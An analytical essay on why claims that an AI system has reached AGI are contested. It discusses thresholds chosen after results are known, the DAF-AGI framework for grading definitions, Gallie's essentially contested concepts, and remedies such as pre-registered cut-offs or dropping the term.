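The evaluators must also be judging the same system. Within days of the claims that Astra was AGI, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that, according to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proof, while Astra formalised and verified it. Anyone who counts the discovery as evidence that Astra is AGI is combining the results of two systems.

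### Cut-offs chosen after the results

The rules used by A and C would count a system that scored 90, 85, 80 and 20 as AGI, while those used by B and D would not. All four rules are respectable, so anyone who already knows the scores can choose one that gives the verdict they want. Even someone committed to using the mean can get either verdict, because the system's mean of 68.75 passes a cut-off of 65 but fails one of 70.

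The more defensible rules there are, the easier it is to find one that gives a preferred verdict. Suppose there are ten, and a system has a 20% chance of passing each. If the outcomes were independent, it would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of passing at least one. The real figure would be lower because rules applied to the same scores are not independent, but an advocate who can choose among the ten still has a considerable advantage. So does a sceptic looking for one that a strong system fails.

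People who announce AGI can use this freedom to select tasks after seeing where a model beats people, so that the model can't fail. People who deny AGI can keep adding requirements. They might concede mathematics, then ask for long-term memory, then for skill with a robot body. Each request may be reasonable, but if no result could change the verdict, we learn nothing about the system from the verdict. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that if nothing can fail a definition, nothing can pass it either.

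There can be good reasons to change a threshold after a result. The change is easier to defend if the reason would have applied had the result gone the other way, if the earlier result still stands under the earlier rule, and if the new rule applies only to later systems. The replacement of the early ARC-AGI tests meets these criteria fairly well, since the designers had evidence of contamination and had planned revisions from the start. Someone who demands a new ability only after a model has passed, and then calls the old test worthless, meets them poorly.

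Blili-Hamelin and colleagues relate this problem to the difference between exploratory research, which looks for ideas, and confirmatory research, which tests an idea stated beforehand. They argue that machine learning researchers often present exploratory findings as confirmatory, and that a term as vague as AGI makes it harder to tell what anyone has confirmed. An evaluator who finds that a cutoff at a mean of 65 sorts the 2025 models sensibly has done useful exploratory work, but the rule isn't really tested until someone applies it unchanged to the 2026 models.

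### DAF-AGI

Aguilera Briones has proposed a way to judge the definitions themselves. This procedure, called DAF-AGI, asks whether independent and competent evaluators could use a definition to settle whether a system is AGI. An assessor gives the definition a low, partial or high mark on five criteria:

- Operationalizability is whether evaluators can turn the definition into a test whose result they would all accept.
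- Generality is whether the definition requires breadth, either across domains fixed in advance or through transfer to conditions nobody prepared the system for.
- Explicitness on autonomy is whether the definition specifies if a system must act on its own or may rely on prompts. Either answer can earn a high mark.
- The reference standard is what a system has to match, such as a particular group of people, and the mark depends on how precisely the definition specifies it.
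- Procedural stability is whether results remain comparable over time.

There is no total score, because a total would hide the differences that the marks show. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who may revise it, who certifies that a system has met it, who has an interest in the verdict, and whether outsiders can check or appeal it.

Aguilera Briones applied the five criteria to an example of each of five kinds of definition. A sixth position, that definitions of AGI embed political and social values, comes from *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper by three of the researchers in Blili-Hamelin's group. Aguilera Briones includes it as a refusal to set any single threshold. The test case was a claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones composed this claim from common arguments and doesn't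 attribute it to any one person.

| Kind of definition and example | Operational | General | Autonomy | Standard | Stable | Is the claim upheld? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: a composite of common wordings | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic: OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Indeterminate |
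| Levels: DeepMind's scheme | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Psychometric: the AGI score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Skill acquisition: Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| No single threshold: *Unsocial Intelligence* | Low | – | – | – | – | No verdict |

Only the performance definition can support the claim. Aguilera Briones traces much of the claim's appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult", which suggests a demanding standard. The AGI score requires a system to match such a person across ten abilities. The claim's standard is much easier to meet, because the system only has to outperform that person on many tasks, which the claimant may choose.

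This does not prove that the claim is false or the stricter definitions are right. A supporter could reply that a system that already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do shouldn't also have to solve contrived puzzles. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for one definition over another, but wants people to make it openly.

The audit shows that good marks and independent oversight don't always go together. A company wrote the Charter, which names nobody to certify the result and can be revised only inside the company. ARC-AGI is backed by a nonprofit and an open competition, but its designers still control the tasks. The AGI score rests on a theory of human intelligence that is older than the dispute about AI, but the score's authors chose the tests and weights and certify the result. Aguilera Briones is especially concerned about countries that regulate AI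 with definitions they had no part in writing, and uses "definitional sovereignty" to mean an institution's capacity to contest, certify and revise such definitions.

The most serious limit of DAF-AGI is that one person, Aguilera Briones, designed the procedure, chose the definitions and gave all the marks. Another assessor might well disagree. For example, Aguilera Briones gives the AGI score a high mark for operationalizability, although Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. Aguilera Briones says that nobody has tested whether independent assessors would agree, and discloses a professional interest because the conclusions support a wider research programme on countries' control over AI.

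The comparison is also uneven because four of the five kinds of definition are represented by a published text, while the performance definition, the only one that supports the claim, is the assessor's own composite. It scores low largely because its wording is vague. A performance definition could score high on most of the criteria if it fixed a broad set of tasks beforehand, named a comparison group and stated that prompted answers count. A strong system might still meet that definition.

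The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the "no" entries in the last column don't apply to current systems. Some of it was incomplete even then. Aguilera Briones relies on the competition winner's score on ARC-AGI-2, although a system built on a commercial model had scored more than twice as high by the end of 2025. A new assessment would need newer results but could keep the marks for the definitions.

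### Why the conflict lasts

One explanation for the disagreement is that the science is young. If so, better experiments should gradually reduce it, as they partly did in the dispute over emergent abilities, where changing the metric showed that some apparent jumps were artefacts. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that researchers have studied human intelligence for generations without agreeing on what it is. Even with better tests of how well a model remembers or reasons, people would still have to decide how much memory should count towards intelligence.

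People also want definitions for different purposes. Aguilera Briones chose adjudication, or public verdicts that independent evaluators can check, but mentions a shared vocabulary, forecasts, and early warnings of danger as alternatives. A safety regulator may prefer a low threshold, since a false alarm may do less harm than a late one. Two companies whose contract depends on AGI need a threshold that neither can dispute. Purpose explains only part of the disagreement, because people still argue after stating their purposes.

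Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, explained why disputes over these thresholds might continue. He noticed that people who disagree about art or democracy often use these words for different purposes, and that even after someone points this out, each side keeps insisting that its own use is the proper one.

A laboratory can have a financial reason to insist that AGI has arrived when it is raising funds, and that it hasn't when regulation is the issue. According to public reports that Aguilera Briones cites, OpenAI's original terms with Microsoft left the first decision about AGI to OpenAI, years before the companies agreed on an outside panel. A financial interest doesn't show that a verdict is dishonest, and because these interests can favor either verdict, they don't predict which one a company will give. They also can't easily explain why academics with no financial stake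 disagree.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that AI companies present AGI as the next stage of human history and themselves as its necessary stewards, and that this story sets the terms in which everyone else debates the subject. If so, disclosure rules would not be enough to counter the companies' influence. The argument is hard to test, because a company that believed the story would publish much the same things as one that used it to attract investors.

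Gallie himself argues that some concepts lead to endless but reasonable disputes. He imagines a game like skittles, with no points or judges, in which one team bowls for speed and another for accuracy. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they sincerely think it plays best. Speed and accuracy both matter, and no general principle determines how much each should count, so argument can't settle which team plays best.

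He gives four conditions that such a concept must meet: it credits something with a valued achievement, the achievement has several parts, people can reasonably rank those parts differently, and what counts as the achievement can change unpredictably. AGI meets all four reasonably well. A fifth condition is that people know others contest their use of the word and have some grasp of the rival criteria. Many people who talk about AGI don't meet this condition, because they assume everyone means the same thing.

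Gallie adds two more conditions to exclude "radically confused" words, which merely hide several separate ideas. The users must all recognise a common model, such as an original team whose play they admire, and their rivalry must plausibly help to carry on what that model achieved. The human mind could be the common model for Chollet, Hendrycks and the researchers at DeepMind, who all want to know whether a machine has the breadth or adaptability of people. It fits the Charter less well, because a system could outperform workers at most paid tasks and still have a very different range of abilities from a person's. The rivalry has probably produced better tests, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that it also encourages a race for top scores with little scientific justification.

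AGI therefore seems to be an essentially contested concept among people who care about human-like breadth. When they argue with people who are really concerned with the labour market, the concept seems confused, and using separate words would resolve the confusion. Those who care about breadth would still disagree about how much weight to give memory, reasoning or learning, and Gallie expects no decisive result of the kind that ends most disputes between scientific theories.

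### Remedies and their objections

Evaluators can fix their cut-offs in advance, as Marcus and Miles Brundage did with their ten tasks. The AGI Society reports that the two said at least eight successes would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. A supporter of Astra therefore can't complain that Marcus invented the tasks in response to Astra, though they can still complain that the tasks are too hard.

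The objection to setting a threshold early is that it may be a bad one, and that developers can train for it once they know it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical even of the ARC tests because they expect media attention to turn any prominent benchmark into another contest for the top score. Keeping test questions secret helps prevent developers from training for them, and dated revisions that apply only to later systems help correct bad thresholds. These measures leave open who should set the threshold.

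Another option is to publish the verdict under many rules. The AGI Society tried something like this by listing tests from across the field's history beside Astra's results, including the imitation game, the Lovelace Test (whether a machine creates something its designers can't explain by how they built it) and Nilsson's Employment Test. Readers can then see whether a favourable verdict depends on one unusual rule.

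Someone still has to choose the rules, though, and readers will be tempted to count how many a system passes. In the invented example, adding three slight variations of A's rule would give the first system five passes out of seven instead of two out of four. Results are also often missing. For both the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society had to refer to evidence from earlier GPT models.

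Evaluators could instead publish a profile of abilities and leave out the label. This suits someone who knows which abilities matter. A person choosing software for a task that lasts several weeks would learn more from GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage than from its total score. But laws and contracts often require a yes or no. An official who receives only a profile has to turn it into a verdict, and may end up choosing among the rules of A, B, C and D without telling anyone.

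The most radical proposal is to stop using the term "AGI". Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI is a technical term whose meaning has slipped, and CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* quotes Sam Altman calling it "not a super useful term" in 2025. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as their guiding goal and pursue several specific ones, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities. Todd, who favours specific milestones, suggests making one of them, the automation of AI research, more precise by asking whether progress would slow more if a company stopped using the AI than if it dismissed all its human researchers.

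Broader terms tend to have the same problems as the ones they replace. "Transformative AI" means AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, which usefully includes systems that are powerful but not general. But as Todd notes, the term doesn't help identify such systems in advance. "Human-level AI" is openly vague, but it could mislead people about a system far above human level in some abilities and far below it in others. AI Futures' milestone of matching top experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks" still needs a list of tasks and a cut-off for "virtually all".

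There is also a practical objection to dropping the term "AGI". Todd observes that people search for it and hardly ever for the alternatives, so companies will probably keep using it. If researchers stopped using it, they would have less influence over what the public takes it to mean. Todd's more modest advice is to check the definition whenever someone uses the term.
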